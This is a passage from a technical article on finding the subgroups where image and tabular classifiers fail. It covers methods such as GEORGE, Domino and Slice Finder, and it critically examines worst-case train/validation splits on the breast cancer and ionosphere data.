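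The first technique, schema completion, is to write a fuller list of subtypes and label each test case with its subtype. CIFAR-100 already has these labels, with five equally sized subtypes in each of its 20 broad classes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a model using only the broad class labels and found that its accuracy on some subtypes was more than 30 percentage points lower than on the class as a whole.

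They then tested two possible causes. Removing 75% of the dolphins from the training data cut accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on the whole marine mammal class fell by only four points. When a quarter of the dolphins were given random labels instead, accuracy on dolphins fell to 73%. The same two changes, made to mountains, lowered accuracy on mountains from 90% to 71% and 73%.

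A radiologist supplied the subtypes for two of the X-ray collections. One, from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, concerns hip fractures. The other, MURA, contains normal and abnormal limb X-rays, and "abnormal" covers fractures, metal implants and worn joints.

The second technique, error auditing, starts from the model's mistakes. A radiologist looked through the errors of a published model on CXR-14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, and noticed that the patients whose collapsed lungs the model missed often had no chest drain, the usual treatment. The radiologist then recorded whether there was a drain in every collapsed-lung case in the test set, including those the model had found, which made it possible to measure performance with and without a drain.

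The table gives the X-ray results. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random abnormal case than to a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Collection | Measure | All cases | Subtypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adelaide hips | Recall | 98.1% | Cervical fractures 91.1%, subtle fractures 90.0% |
| MURA | AUC | 0.91 | Metal implants 0.98, worn joints 0.76 |
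| CXR-14, collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | With drain 0.94, without drain 0.77 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues put the gaps at up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They consider the MURA gap unlikely to matter to patients, because worn joints are rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. The drain result is much more serious. Patients with a drain are already being treated, and they made up 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set, so the overall figure mostly measured how well the model detected cases already under treatment. The model's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% of the time for those without.

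The third technique is clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar cases. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues divided each class into two to five clusters, using the numbers that the model computes just before its final answer. They compared clusters with high and low error rates, ignoring any with 100 cases or fewer. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one, so the method would have pointed to the problem without a radiologist's audit. It also separated out bears, forests and lamps in CIFAR-100. It failed on MURA, where worn joints made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, and metal implants were about equally common in both.

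Each technique can miss some subsets. Schema completion finds only the subsets that whoever wrote the list thought of, so it would have found chest drains only if someone had suspected them in advance. A new treatment can also make the list out of date. An audit relies on the auditor noticing a pattern in the errors, and a rare subtype may produce too few errors to form a visible one. Clustering works only if the model represents the subtype differently from other cases and there are enough cases of it. The Adelaide data contained only 38 subtle fractures, so under the 100-case rule any cluster containing them would have consisted mostly of other fractures.

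### Automated search with GEORGE

Later methods automate more of the clustering. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) presents GEORGE, a good method to learn from because its steps are simple and its developers compared the result with the truth.

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way and run each case through it. Keep the activations of the last layer before the output. This list of numbers is the case's embedding, and similar cases tend to have similar embeddings.
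2. Compress the embeddings to a few dimensions.
3. Cluster the cases of each class separately, since clustering everything together would mostly recover the classes. GEORGE chooses the number of clusters by how well separated they are, splits them further to catch small ones, and discards splits that look spurious.
4. Calculate the accuracy in each cluster and rank the clusters. The lowest figure is an estimate of the worst-subclass accuracy.

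GEORGE then trains a second model to do well on the worst cluster. In an evaluation, a person would instead look at cases from the clusters with the lowest accuracy, including both cases the model got right and cases it got wrong, and try to name what the cases in each cluster have in common.

The model's own embeddings are likely to contain information that distinguishes subtypes on which its accuracy differs, because its answer depends only on the embedding. If two subtypes of a class had the same distribution of embeddings, the model would be equally accurate on both. So if accuracy differs by 30 points, the share of cases whose embeddings fall where the model gives the wrong answer also differs by 30 points. The less accurate subtype may not form a separate cluster, though, because hard cases of many different kinds can sit together near the boundary between classes.

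Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four datasets whose subclasses they knew but withheld from the method. Waterbirds contains land birds and water birds, 95% of them on the matching background. In U-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest, and 95% of the 8s are missing. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and only 6% of the blond people are men. ISIC is the collection of skin lesions with coloured patches. These are the results for ordinary training, as accuracy except for ISIC, where they are AUC:

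| Dataset | Overall | Worst cluster | True worst subclass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 76.8% | 63.3% |
| U-MNIST | 98.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |
| CelebA | 95.7% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| ISIC | 0.957 | 0.893 | 0.922 (no patch) or 0.875 (biopsy needed) |

Accuracy on the worst cluster is a much better guide to worst-case accuracy than overall accuracy is. The CelebA model's 56.7% on its worst cluster, compared with 95.7% overall, is enough to show that something is wrong. But 56.7% overestimates the model's worst-case accuracy by 16 points, and the Waterbirds estimate is 13 points too high. After the second round of training, the CelebA estimate was still 17 points too high.

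The clusters were too mixed to give a more accurate estimate. In the training data, the cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but only 14% of the images in that cluster showed blond men. When Sohoni and colleagues used embeddings from BiT, a general-purpose image model, blond men made up 93% of the matching cluster, and the worst-cluster estimate dropped to 33.9%, which is slightly too low. On the other three datasets, however, the classifier's own embeddings worked better than BiT's.

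On ISIC, the method also found a subtype that the original labels left out. In 70% of runs, it split the benign lesions without a patch further, and at least 77% of the images in one cluster showed lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose. A hospital that set the model's alarm threshold using all the images would get lower recall than it intended on these difficult lesions.

### Methods that use the errors

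GEORGE looks at errors only after it has formed the clusters. Other methods use them while forming the groups, which this literature usually calls slices. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, take embeddings from a model trained on pairs of images and text. They then assume that each case belongs to one of a fixed number of slices, and that each slice has its own typical embedding, mix of true labels and mix of model answers. For a case with embedding z, label y and answer ŷ, the fit maximises the logarithm of

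sum over slices j of P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

added up over all cases. With γ = 0, this is ordinary clustering by appearance. A larger γ favours slices whose members share the same kind of error, such as false alarms, at some cost to how alike they look.

Because the embeddings also cover text, Domino can suggest a name for a slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the most common class, and looks for the phrase whose embedding best matches the result.

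A case can enter one of these slices because the model got it wrong, since membership depends partly on the label and the model's answer together. The error rate inside the slice can then be higher than among all the cases that fit its description. This is easy to see in the method from *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), which works with models that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then derive the class from them. The method clusters only the misclassified cases, by the concepts that led to the error, so accuracy in every cluster is zero by construction. Such clusters are useful as hypotheses. To measure accuracy, the evaluator has to turn a cluster's description into a rule, apply it to every case and count the correct answers too, as the radiologist did with the chest drains.

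### Search over recorded features

When the data are a table, a computer can search the feature conditions directly, and the groups it finds already have names. Chung and colleagues' Slice Finder begins with single conditions such as "education = doctorate". For each one, it compares the average loss inside the group with the average loss outside it, and divides the difference by the typical spread of the losses:

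effect size = √2 × (loss inside − loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

Slice Finder reports a group if the difference in loss is statistically significant and the effect size is above a threshold. Otherwise, it narrows the group by adding a second condition and tests again, then a third. In one example, a model that predicts income had an average loss of 0.35 overall and 0.56 on the roughly 400 people with doctorates, an effect size of 0.33.

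Slice Finder ranks large groups with few conditions first, and it doesn't search within a group it has already reported. This keeps the output short but can hide the worst intersection. In the Gender Shades results for Microsoft's classifier, the error rate was 12.9% on darker-skinned people and 0.7% on lighter-skinned people. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the effect size is 0.50. With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some experiments, the search would report darker-skinned people as a group and never test darker-skinned women, whose error rate was 20.8%. An evaluator should therefore break down every reported group by the remaining attributes.

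*AutoSlicer* (2022) adds a minimum group size and a maximum number of conditions, and skips subsets of groups it has already found. A decision tree trained to predict the errors is simpler, but its groups can't overlap, so if two weak groups share cases, it will find at most one of them whole.

### How often the searches succeed

Nobody has a full list of a real model's failures, so researchers plant some and check whether a method finds them. Chung and colleagues chose random groups and flipped half the labels in each. Their search over conditions recovered these groups more accurately than a decision tree did, and both did much better than plain clustering.

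Eyuboglu and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted three kinds of weakness: subtypes that were rare in training, lacked a misleading cue, or had many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods found them in at most 23% of the settings. For photographs, Domino's first suggested phrase was the right name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of weakness.

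With real trained models on photographs, the classifier's own activations did nearly 15 points worse than embeddings from outside models. The gap was much smaller for misleading cues, probably because a model that relies on a cue has to represent it. For those cues, Domino did worse than simply sorting cases by true label and model answer. Given these results and the mixed ones for BiT, running a search with both kinds of embedding seems sensible.

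More recent methods do better on similar tests. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports that its method scores higher than competing methods for all three kinds of weakness on a public benchmark of 886 settings. But the usual score, precision at k, measures only the share of the k most typical cases in a slice that belong to the planted group. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers prefer this measure because a method may split or merge the planted groups, which makes it hard to say how much of each one it found. A method can get its top ten cases right and still give a poor estimate of the group's size or accuracy.

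The planted groups also come from categories that someone had already labelled, and real failures may not follow such categories. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model has no systematic failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give a false sense of security. Similarly, *The Spotlight* (2021), which searches for dense regions of high loss, says its method can show that a systematic error exists but can't prove that a model has none.

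### Missing records and signal-level failures

Hospitals often lack even basic records, such as age or camera type. Li and colleagues' method, CAPRA, predicts them from the image and uses a small set of images with known records to correct the predicted probabilities. It never uses the same patient's images for both fitting the correction and checking it. The evaluator then compares accuracy across the predicted groups. In their tests on retinal photographs, 2% to 5% of the metadata labels were enough to get most of the benefit.

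The predicted groups resembled the real ones fairly well. They agreed with the main recorded attribute for 83% of the retinal photographs, 82% of the skin images and 71% of the chest X-rays. The size of the gap was much less reliable:

| Images | Gap with true records | Gap with predicted records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retina | 4.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Skin | 33.4 points | 10.8 points |
| Chest | 6.3 points | 22.5 points |

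Predicted attributes, such as a patient's age, can suggest which groups to check, but they are a poor basis for reporting how badly a model performs on a group. One possible reason is that a blurred image can cause both a wrong diagnosis and a wrong guess about the patient's age.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, asked whether discovered groups reveal more than recorded ones. They first added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, both correlated with the disease in training, and treated only one as known. A version of Domino that did not use the true labels recovered the accuracy gap due to the hidden mark. On unaltered chest X-rays, it found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. None of the 20 recorded attributes revealed groups with accuracy that low.

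The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of the discovered groups. The lowest accuracy among the 15 discovered groups will tend to be lower than the lowest among two groups, such as men and women, even if the groups are random. The most striking result, 5% accuracy on a group of 738 skin lesions, has another likely explanation. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so the model must have called at least 680 benign lesions malignant. The method groups cases partly by the model's answer, and when a disease is rare, a group of positive answers will often consist mostly of false alarms. These are worth knowing about, but measuring the model's precision would have revealed them.

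*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) argues that embeddings can miss some failures. Networks learn to ignore variations such as sharpness or sensor noise, so their embeddings may not record the variation that caused a failure. Halimi and colleagues instead clustered X-rays by their frequency profiles, which describe how much of each image consists of broad shapes and how much of fine detail.

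They also tested random clusters of the same sizes and class mix, a control that Bissoto and colleagues' comparison needed. AUC varied more between their own clusters than between the random ones, in some cases almost twice as much, so the frequency profile carries information about where models fail. In one collection, the worst slice for fluid around the lungs had an AUC of 0.645, whereas groups defined by age, sex and view ranged from 0.824 to 0.863.

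That 0.645 is less impressive than it looks, because it matches the figure for the "outliers". Halimi and colleagues made that group by pooling all clusters with fewer than ten images, so the slice is probably a mixture of unusual images with no single description. In another hospital's data, the outliers did better than average for two of the three findings. The argument about embeddings also needs qualifying, because if a classifier is less accurate on noisy images of a given class, their final embeddings must differ somehow from those of clear ones. But the noisy images may differ only in lying closer to the boundary, among other hard cases. A cluster would then reveal the errors but not that the images are noisy. Groups based on simple image measurements, such as sharpness and brightness, are easy to add to the recorded ones.

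### Confirming a subset on fresh data

A search over many groups will find some that look bad even when none are. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on every part of the data, and an evaluator divides 800 test images into 40 groups of 20. On average, about five groups will score 80% or less, and there is an 83% chance that the lowest group will score 75% or less. Someone who then looks at that group will probably find something its images share, since most sets of 20 images have something in common.

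Significance tests don't solve this unless they allow for the number of tests run. At the usual 5% level, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm, as Chung and colleagues note, and a search may run thousands. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes real failures hard to detect. Slice Finder uses a more flexible method called alpha-investing. It starts with a total allowance of error probability, uses some on each test and adds more whenever a test finds a significant difference. This keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a set fraction of the expected number of discoveries. The order of the tests matters, so Slice Finder begins with simple, large groups, where real differences are easiest to detect.

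Even when a weak group is real, the search tends to exaggerate how weak it is. The group came out lowest partly because of its true accuracy and partly because of bad luck in the sample. Measuring its accuracy on new cases removes this bias, because the bad luck won't repeat. Bissoto and colleagues formed their groups on validation data and measured accuracy on separate test data.

To test a named subtype, the evaluator writes down the rule that defines it, stops adjusting the rule, and applies it to labelled cases that weren't used in the search. If the rule needs human judgement, as "no chest drain visible" does, the people who apply it shouldn't know which cases the classifier got wrong. An ordinary held-out set may contain only a handful of examples of a rare subtype, so the evaluator may have to collect more.

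## Testing on the hardest split of the data

A classifier that does poorly on a subset of the data has usually been trained on at least some cases of that kind. Its accuracy may be even lower on kinds of cases missing from the training data, such as patients at a clinic who differ from all earlier patients. An evaluator can simulate this by keeping the difficult cases out of training and then testing on them. A worst-case split divides the data into training and validation sets to make validation as hard as possible.

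### The case against random folds

Boris Kovalerchuk, a computer scientist at Central Washington University, and several co-authors have argued for such splits. They object that ordinary cross-validation tries very few of the possible divisions. There are about 7 × 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 68 validation cases out of 683, and tenfold cross-validation uses ten of them. According to *Full interpretable machine learning in 2D with inline coordinates*, the resulting average accuracy may be too high, which could mislead people in life-critical uses such as cancer diagnosis.

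They propose to judge a learning method by its accuracy on the worst split instead. If acc(L, S) is the accuracy of learning method L on the validation part of split S, after training on the rest, the aim is to find the method that achieves

max over L of (min over S of acc(L, S))

In other words, find the lowest accuracy of each method over all splits, then choose the method for which this lowest figure is highest.

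The criterion is named after the Shannon function, which comes from a different problem. *Modeling of Phenomena and Dynamic Logic of Phenomena* (2010) describes the Shannon function for the task of reconstructing an unknown yes-or-no function of n yes-or-no inputs by looking up its value for one combination of inputs at a time. The unknown function is monotone, meaning that switching an input from no to yes never switches the output from yes to no. The Shannon function is the number of lookups that the best strategy needs in its worst case. With three inputs, it is six, out of eight possible combinations.

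That problem has an exact solution, but nobody can train a model on 10⁹⁴ splits, so Kovalerchuk and his co-authors look for one split that seems very hard. Accuracy on that split can't be lower than the minimum over all splits, so *Interpretable Machine Learning for Self-Service High-Risk Decision-Making* (Recaido and Kovalerchuk, 2022) calls it an "upper estimate" of the worst case.

### One fold with all the hard cases

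The main example in *Full interpretable machine learning in 2D with inline coordinates* uses the Wisconsin breast cancer data, a standard collection of 683 complete cases, 444 benign and 239 malignant, with nine measurements each. The algorithm draws the cases on a plane and looks for boxes that contain only one class, setting aside the cases in each box before it looks for the next. It covers all 683 cases with 13 boxes. Four of the boxes contain only 7, 4, 4 and 1 cases, and all 16 are benign.

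Suppose that all 16 fall in one validation fold of 68. The algorithm can't find the four small boxes, because the training data contain no cases from them. If it finds the other nine boxes and labels the 16 cases malignant, accuracy in that fold is 52/68 = 76.47%. If the other nine folds are perfect, the average is

(76.47% + 9 × 100%) / 10 = 97.65%

If the algorithm also gets the other 52 cases in the fold wrong, it scores 0% in that fold and 90% on average, which is the counting limit for ten folds.

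These figures come from a thought experiment, and the 0% would be very hard to reach. The largest box holds 382 benign cases, and a validation fold with the usual class proportions would contain about 38 of them. The algorithm would still draw a large box around the remaining 344, so it could miss only held-out cases near the edge. The 16 errors would all be false alarms, so the example doesn't show a missed cancer, the error that most worries Kovalerchuk and his co-authors.

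It does show that random splitting is a hopeless way to find the worst fold. The probability that one particular fold of 68 contains all 16 cases is

(68/683) × (67/682) × … × (53/668) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷

With ten folds, the probability that any one fold contains all 16 cases is about 1.6 in 10¹⁶. Even among a billion random tenfold divisions, the chance of finding such a fold is only about one in six million. In a typical division, the 16 cases are spread across the folds, and the training data keep most of the cases in each small box, except the box that has only one case.

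### What random folds do well

Trying only a few splits is less of a problem when the evaluator wants to know average performance. Tenfold cross-validation, for example, tests every case exactly once. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) divide the uncertainty of a cross-validated average into two parts, one from the sample of data and one from the random assignment of cases to splits. For a given training size, the sample contributes the same amount under every scheme they consider. The assignment adds uncertainty when some cases happen to count more than others.

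In k-fold cross-validation, every case counts equally in both testing and training, so to a first approximation the way cases are assigned to folds adds no uncertainty to the average. If an evaluator instead draws validation sets at random repeatedly, some cases get tested more often than others, which makes the average less certain. Trying more splits therefore doesn't in itself improve the estimate.

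The average accuracy across folds tends, if anything, to slightly underestimate accuracy on new cases that resemble the sample, because each model trains on only 90% of the data. But a developer who picks the model from the fold with the highest accuracy and quotes that fold's figure may overstate the model's accuracy.

O'Connell and Speiser's result assumes that the assignment of cases to splits doesn't depend on the data. A worst-case split deliberately breaks this assumption, so it can't replace cross-validation as an estimate of average accuracy. It is meant to show what happens when the training data lack a kind of case that later appears.

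In *Non-linear Visual Knowledge Discovery with Elliptic Paired Coordinates*, McDonald and Kovalerchuk (2021) explain the mechanism with the Iris data, which contain measurements of 150 flowers from three species. Three rectangles on their plot label 148 of the flowers correctly. The algorithm will draw the rectangles in the right places if the training data include flowers from the area where two species meet. But if all those flowers are in the validation fold, it can draw a rectangle too high or too low without making any training errors. They suggest that a visual search for this fold could replace cross-validation. That goes too far, because someone choosing a classifier usually needs to know its average accuracy as well.

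### Finding the region where classes overlap

Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, describe how to automatically build a hard split for classifiers that reduce each case to a single score. A linear classifier, for example, multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold T.

1. Fit the classifier to all the data and place every case on a line according to its score.
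2. Find the misclassified cases with the lowest and highest scores. If the classifier makes no errors, use T for both bounds.
3. Take every case between these bounds as the validation set, including those that the classifier labels correctly. If the interval covers more than 90% of the range of scores, shorten it.
4. Train a new classifier on the cases outside the interval and test it on those inside.

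Williams and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Boosting of Classification Models with Human-in-the-Loop Computational Visual Knowledge Discovery*, define the interval more formally. Call the class that should score above T "upper" and the class that should score below it "lower". Let a be the lowest score of any misclassified upper case and b the highest score of any misclassified lower case. Every case that scores below a is then a lower case, and every case that scores above b is an upper case. The classes can therefore overlap only in the interval from a to b, which contains every error.

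In the paper's example with 100 flowers from two species, a linear classifier makes two errors, both among the eight flowers in the interval. Its accuracy is therefore 98% overall and 75% in the interval. A second linear classifier, fitted to those eight flowers alone, labelled all of them correctly. This is weak evidence that the second classifier would help with new flowers, because a linear classifier with four measurements can separate eight typical points perfectly about 77% of the time even when the labels are random.

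Williams and Kovalerchuk also describe the region as a box in the original measurements, running from the lowest to the highest value of each measurement among the misclassified cases. They warn that the box can exaggerate the region. If two misclassified cases differ widely on several measurements, the box may include many combinations of values that no misclassified case has.

### The breast cancer result in counts

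Huber and colleagues applied their procedure to the breast cancer data and to the ionosphere data, a set of 351 radar returns labelled "good" or "bad". For each dataset, they fitted one linear classifier to all the cases (the full model), one only to the cases outside the region (the restricted model) and one only to the cases inside it (the local model). They report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

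| | Cancer, in region | Cancer, outside | Ionosphere, in region | Ionosphere, outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 153 | 530 | 187 | 164 |
| Full model | 140 | 530 | 155 | 164 |
| Restricted model | 122 | 530 | 147 | 163 |
| Local model | 134 | – | 169 | – |

The full model's row follows from its total number of errors, assuming that all of them lie in the region.

On the cancer data, the full model makes 13 errors in 683 cases, so its accuracy is 98.1%. The region holds 22.4% of the cases. The restricted model makes no errors on the 530 cases it was trained on, but it makes 31 on the 153 in the region, an accuracy of 79.74%. These 31 errors are 4.5% of all the data, which puts the restricted model's overall accuracy at 95.5%. (Huber and colleagues give the accuracy in the region as 79.24% in one place, and so arrive at 95.35% overall.)

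The paper presents the 79.7% as a fall from 98.1% in a bad scenario, but the two figures belong to different models, and a hospital would use the full model. The full model's accuracy in the region itself is 140/153 = 91.5%, which is easy to confuse with the 79.7%.

The 91.5% is relevant if borderline cases become more common but still resemble those in the training data. If half of a clinic's patients fell in the region, and accuracy inside and outside it did not change, the full model would classify 95.8% of them correctly. The 79.7% is relevant if the training data had no borderline cases. It reflects the learning method and the data more than the finished classifier. A developer could use it to decide whether to collect more borderline cases before training.

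### Why the region is bound to look hard

The 91.5% is less informative than it seems. The region includes all 13 errors by construction, so its accuracy is the lowest possible for a subset of this size, 1 − 13/153.

The size of the region is also fragile, because it depends on two cases. Suppose one more case has a wrong label and a score far from the threshold, so the region doubles to 306 cases to include it. This extra error brings the model's total in the region to 14, but raises its accuracy there from 91.5% to 95.4%.

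The restricted model's 79.7% isn't determined in this way, because removing the region changes the training. But the rise from 13 to 31 errors has several possible causes. The restricted model was trained without the borderline cases and on 22% less data, and it was tested on new cases, while the full model was tested on its own training data. Recaido and Kovalerchuk report that logistic regression, another linear method, has 96.8% accuracy in ordinary tenfold cross-validation on the same data. That is about 22 errors, so testing on new cases could account for perhaps half of the increase.

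As a control, the evaluator could repeatedly hold out 153 random cases with the same class mix and train on the rest. The results would show the effect of less training data and new test cases. To isolate the effect of the cases' difficulty, the evaluator could also cross-validate on all the data and count the errors on the 153 borderline cases. The difference between that count and the restricted model's 31 errors would then mostly reflect the missing training cases.

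### What the ionosphere data add

The ionosphere data show why this control matters. The full model makes 32 errors in 351 cases, an accuracy of 90.9%. In the region, which holds more than half the data, its accuracy is 82.9%. A model trained without the region is 78.6% accurate there and makes only eight more errors than the full model, compared with 18 more on the cancer data.

The restricted model makes 41 errors in all, including one outside the region, for an overall accuracy of 88.3%. Huber and colleagues also report ordinary tenfold cross-validation for linear discriminant analysis, the method they used to set the weights, and its accuracy averages only 85.8%, or about 50 errors. The supposedly worst-case overall figure can be better than the ordinary average because it counts 164 cases that the restricted model was trained on. Results on training cases shouldn't be added to results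 on held-out cases, and only the 78.6% accuracy measures performance on the hard part.

The local model gets 169 of the 187 cases in the region right, 14 more than the full model. Some of this gain may be overfitting, since each case has 34 measurements and the local model was tested on its own training data. Ordinary cross-validation gives better evidence that a straight-line rule is part of the problem: random forests and support vector machines, which can fit curved boundaries, both reached 93.4%.

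Cases of different classes can have similar scores on one line even when their measurements differ. These cases overlap only for this classifier, so a different kind of model may separate them. If their measurements are also similar, changing the model won't help much. An evaluator can test several kinds of model on the same region to get a first idea of which problem they have. If all the models fail on the same cases, true class overlap is more likely, although wrong labels would produce the same pattern.

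### Eight models on four hard sets

Recaido and Kovalerchuk compared eight standard learning methods on the breast cancer data, using ordinary tenfold cross-validation and a hard split. To find the hard cases, they plotted the data so that the most informative measurements had the most influence on the plot. They drew a box around an area where the two classes were heavily mixed and took 68 cases, a tenth of the data, from it.

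Huber and colleagues tested the same eight methods on three other hard sets. One was the region of 153 cases described above. The other two had 50 cases each, which they picked by eye from plots. For the second of these, they first added two new features from principal component analysis, a method that combines the measurements into a few features that capture most of the variation. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

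| Method | Tenfold average | Lowest fold | 68 by eye | 50 by eye | Region of 153 | 50 by eye, with added features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 94.7 | 91.3 | 82.5 | 100 | 77 | 46 |
| Support vector machine | 97.1 | 92.8 | 80.8 | 96 | 84 | 52 |
| Random forest | 96.6 | 92.8 | 80.8 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.2 | 91.3 | 82.3 | 91 | 84 | 54 |
| Logistic regression | 96.8 | 92.7 | 79.4 | 100 | 85 | 56 |
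| Naive Bayes | 96.1 | 92.7 | 86.7 | 100 | 82 | 60 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 96.2 | 91.2 | 79.4 | 100 | 81 | 42 |
| Neural network | 95.5 | 89.8 | 79.4 | 98 | 85 | 44 |
| Average | 96.3 | 91.8 | 81.4 | 98 | 82 | 51 |

Every method did clearly worse on the 68 cases than on the random fold where it scored lowest. The ranking of the methods also changed. Nearest neighbours, which labels a case by its most similar training cases, was best in ordinary cross-validation. Naive Bayes, which weighs each measurement as if it were independent of the others, rose from sixth in ordinary cross-validation to first on the hard split.

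Recaido and Kovalerchuk take this as a reason to consider different models for high-risk decisions. The evidence for naive Bayes in particular is weak. It classified about 59 of the 68 cases correctly, and nearest neighbours about 56. On the region of 153 cases, nearest neighbours was ahead by about three. Naive Bayes did better on both sets of 50, but all four hard sets come from the same 683 cases and may share many of them, so they aren't independent tests.

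Model rankings can also change between random splits. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) gives the example of a model that beats another with five folds but loses to it with ten. The second model may need the extra training data that ten folds provide, or the test cases may happen to suit it. Either could also explain a change in ranking on a hard split.

### How much depends on who picks the cases

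Huber and colleagues reported average accuracies of 98%, 82% and 51% on three held-out sets. They used the same data and learning methods each time, so the difference comes from how they chose the held-out cases and how many they took. A reader who sees a worst-case accuracy of 82% therefore needs to know how the researchers found the worst case.

The 98% is higher than the methods' ordinary average of 96.3%. Huber and colleagues had picked those 50 cases because they looked likely to be misclassified, but the plot separated the classes poorly and the cases turned out to be easy. They acknowledged that this attempt had failed. Without the other results for comparison, the 98% could have been mistaken for proof that the classifier was very robust.

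The results in Wagle and Kovalerchuk's *Self-service Data Classification Using Interactive Visualization and Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) are hard to interpret for this reason. They also chose folds by eye on the breast cancer data, putting the tenth of the cases that looked hardest in the first fold, the next tenth in the second, and so on. Their rules reached 99.56% accuracy when a person drew them (three errors in 683 cases) and 99.71% when a genetic algorithm helped (two errors). None of the eight standard methods exceeded 97.2% on random folds.

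The rules may be excellent, the folds may have been easy, or the people choosing the rules may have already seen the held-out cases on the plots. Running a few standard methods on the same folds would show whether the folds were easy. Hiding the validation cases until the rules were final would rule out the last possibility.

The 51% has the opposite problem. It means about 25 errors in 50 cases, and in ordinary cross-validation the eight methods average about 25 errors each on the whole dataset. The hard set may contain largely the same errors that ordinary cross-validation finds, concentrated in fewer cases. Two methods scored below 45%, which is worse than tossing a coin. This can happen when the held-out cases look like typical members of the other class, because a method that has learned the usual pattern well will get them wrong.

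Some of those cases may have the wrong label. If 1% of the labels in the breast cancer data were wrong, there would be about seven such cases. A good classifier would appear to get all of them wrong, which would lower its measured accuracy by one percentage point in ordinary cross-validation, but by ten points if all seven were in a hard fold of 68. Someone who knows the subject should check the labels in a hard set before anybody draws conclusions from the result.

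### Splits by time, by site and by search

The Shannon-function criterion takes the minimum over a set of splits, and an evaluator can leave some possible splits out of that set. Using a rule to choose the splits makes the minimum more informative, just as requiring a rule to pick out the subset did for the unrestricted worst case. The obvious rules for splits describe how the classifier could encounter unfamiliar cases in use.

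In a split by site, the evaluator holds out one whole hospital, trains on the others and repeats this for each hospital. With eight hospitals there are only eight splits, so the evaluator can find the worst one by trying them all. The result estimates performance at a new hospital of a similar kind. Splitting by site also avoids a common flaw of random folds, which can put one patient's scans in both the training and the validation data. However, eight hospitals are a small sample of the places where someone might use the classifier.

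In a split by time, the evaluator trains on older cases and tests on newer ones. This matches how most classifiers are used, on cases newer than their training data. The evaluator can repeat the test with later cut-off dates. However, the most recent period may be unusual, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the patients, the equipment or the labelling changed.

Either kind of split can turn out to be easy. The held-out hospital might have easier patients than the others, and accuracy might rise. Low accuracy on such a split is therefore evidence of a problem, whereas low accuracy in a region drawn around the model's errors is partly a result of how someone drew the region. But good accuracy at eight hospitals doesn't rule out failure at a ninth that has a kind of patient none of them had.

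A program can also search for a hard split directly. It could group similar cases into clusters, hold out each cluster in turn and keep the split with the lowest accuracy. Or it could swap cases between the training and validation data, retrain the classifier and keep every swap that lowers accuracy. Swapping single cases allows more possible splits, but it needs far more training runs and tends to fill the validation data with mislabeled and unusual cases. Holding out whole clusters gives less extreme results, which are easier to connect to a situation that could occur.

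The breast cancer and ionosphere experiments include no split by time or site, so they don't show whether accuracy in an overlap region predicts accuracy at a new hospital. It may not, because a new hospital may differ in ways unrelated to class overlap, such as a different scanner that shifts every measurement by the same amount. If the data record the site and date, an evaluator should start with splits by site and time and use an overlap region as an additional test.

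### Building a hard split

The procedure of Huber and colleagues needs a few changes before its result can support a comparison between models:

1. Set aside a random test set and leave it alone until the end.
2. On the remaining data, use cross-validation to score every case with a model that wasn't trained on it.
3. Decide in advance what share of the cases to hold out, such as 10%, and take the ones that score closest to the threshold. A fixed share stops one extreme error from changing the size of the region.
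4. Choose the cases using the average score of several kinds of model, after putting the scores on a common scale. A region based on one model's scores may be unfairly hard for that model.
5. Check the labels of the chosen cases.
6. Train each model without these cases and test it on them. Then do the same with random sets that have the same size and class mix.
7. Count each model's errors on the same hard cases in ordinary cross-validation, where the training data include similar cases.

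Suppose a model is 97% accurate on the random sets. On the hard set, it is 88% accurate in ordinary cross-validation and 80% accurate when the training data leave out all the hard cases. The drop from 97% to 88% shows how much harder these cases are for the model, and the drop from 88% to 80% shows how much it depends on having similar cases in the training data. A second model that scores 96%, 86% and 85% is slightly less accurate on the first two tests but depends much less on having seen similar cases. That could matter if the classifier will be used in a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data.

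The evaluator can also apply the same score limits to the random test set from the first step and measure the final model's accuracy on the cases that fall between them. This gives a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on borderline cases, but if the test set has 500 cases and a tenth are borderline, the estimate is based on only about 50 cases.

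## Keeping small samples from distorting the worst-case figure

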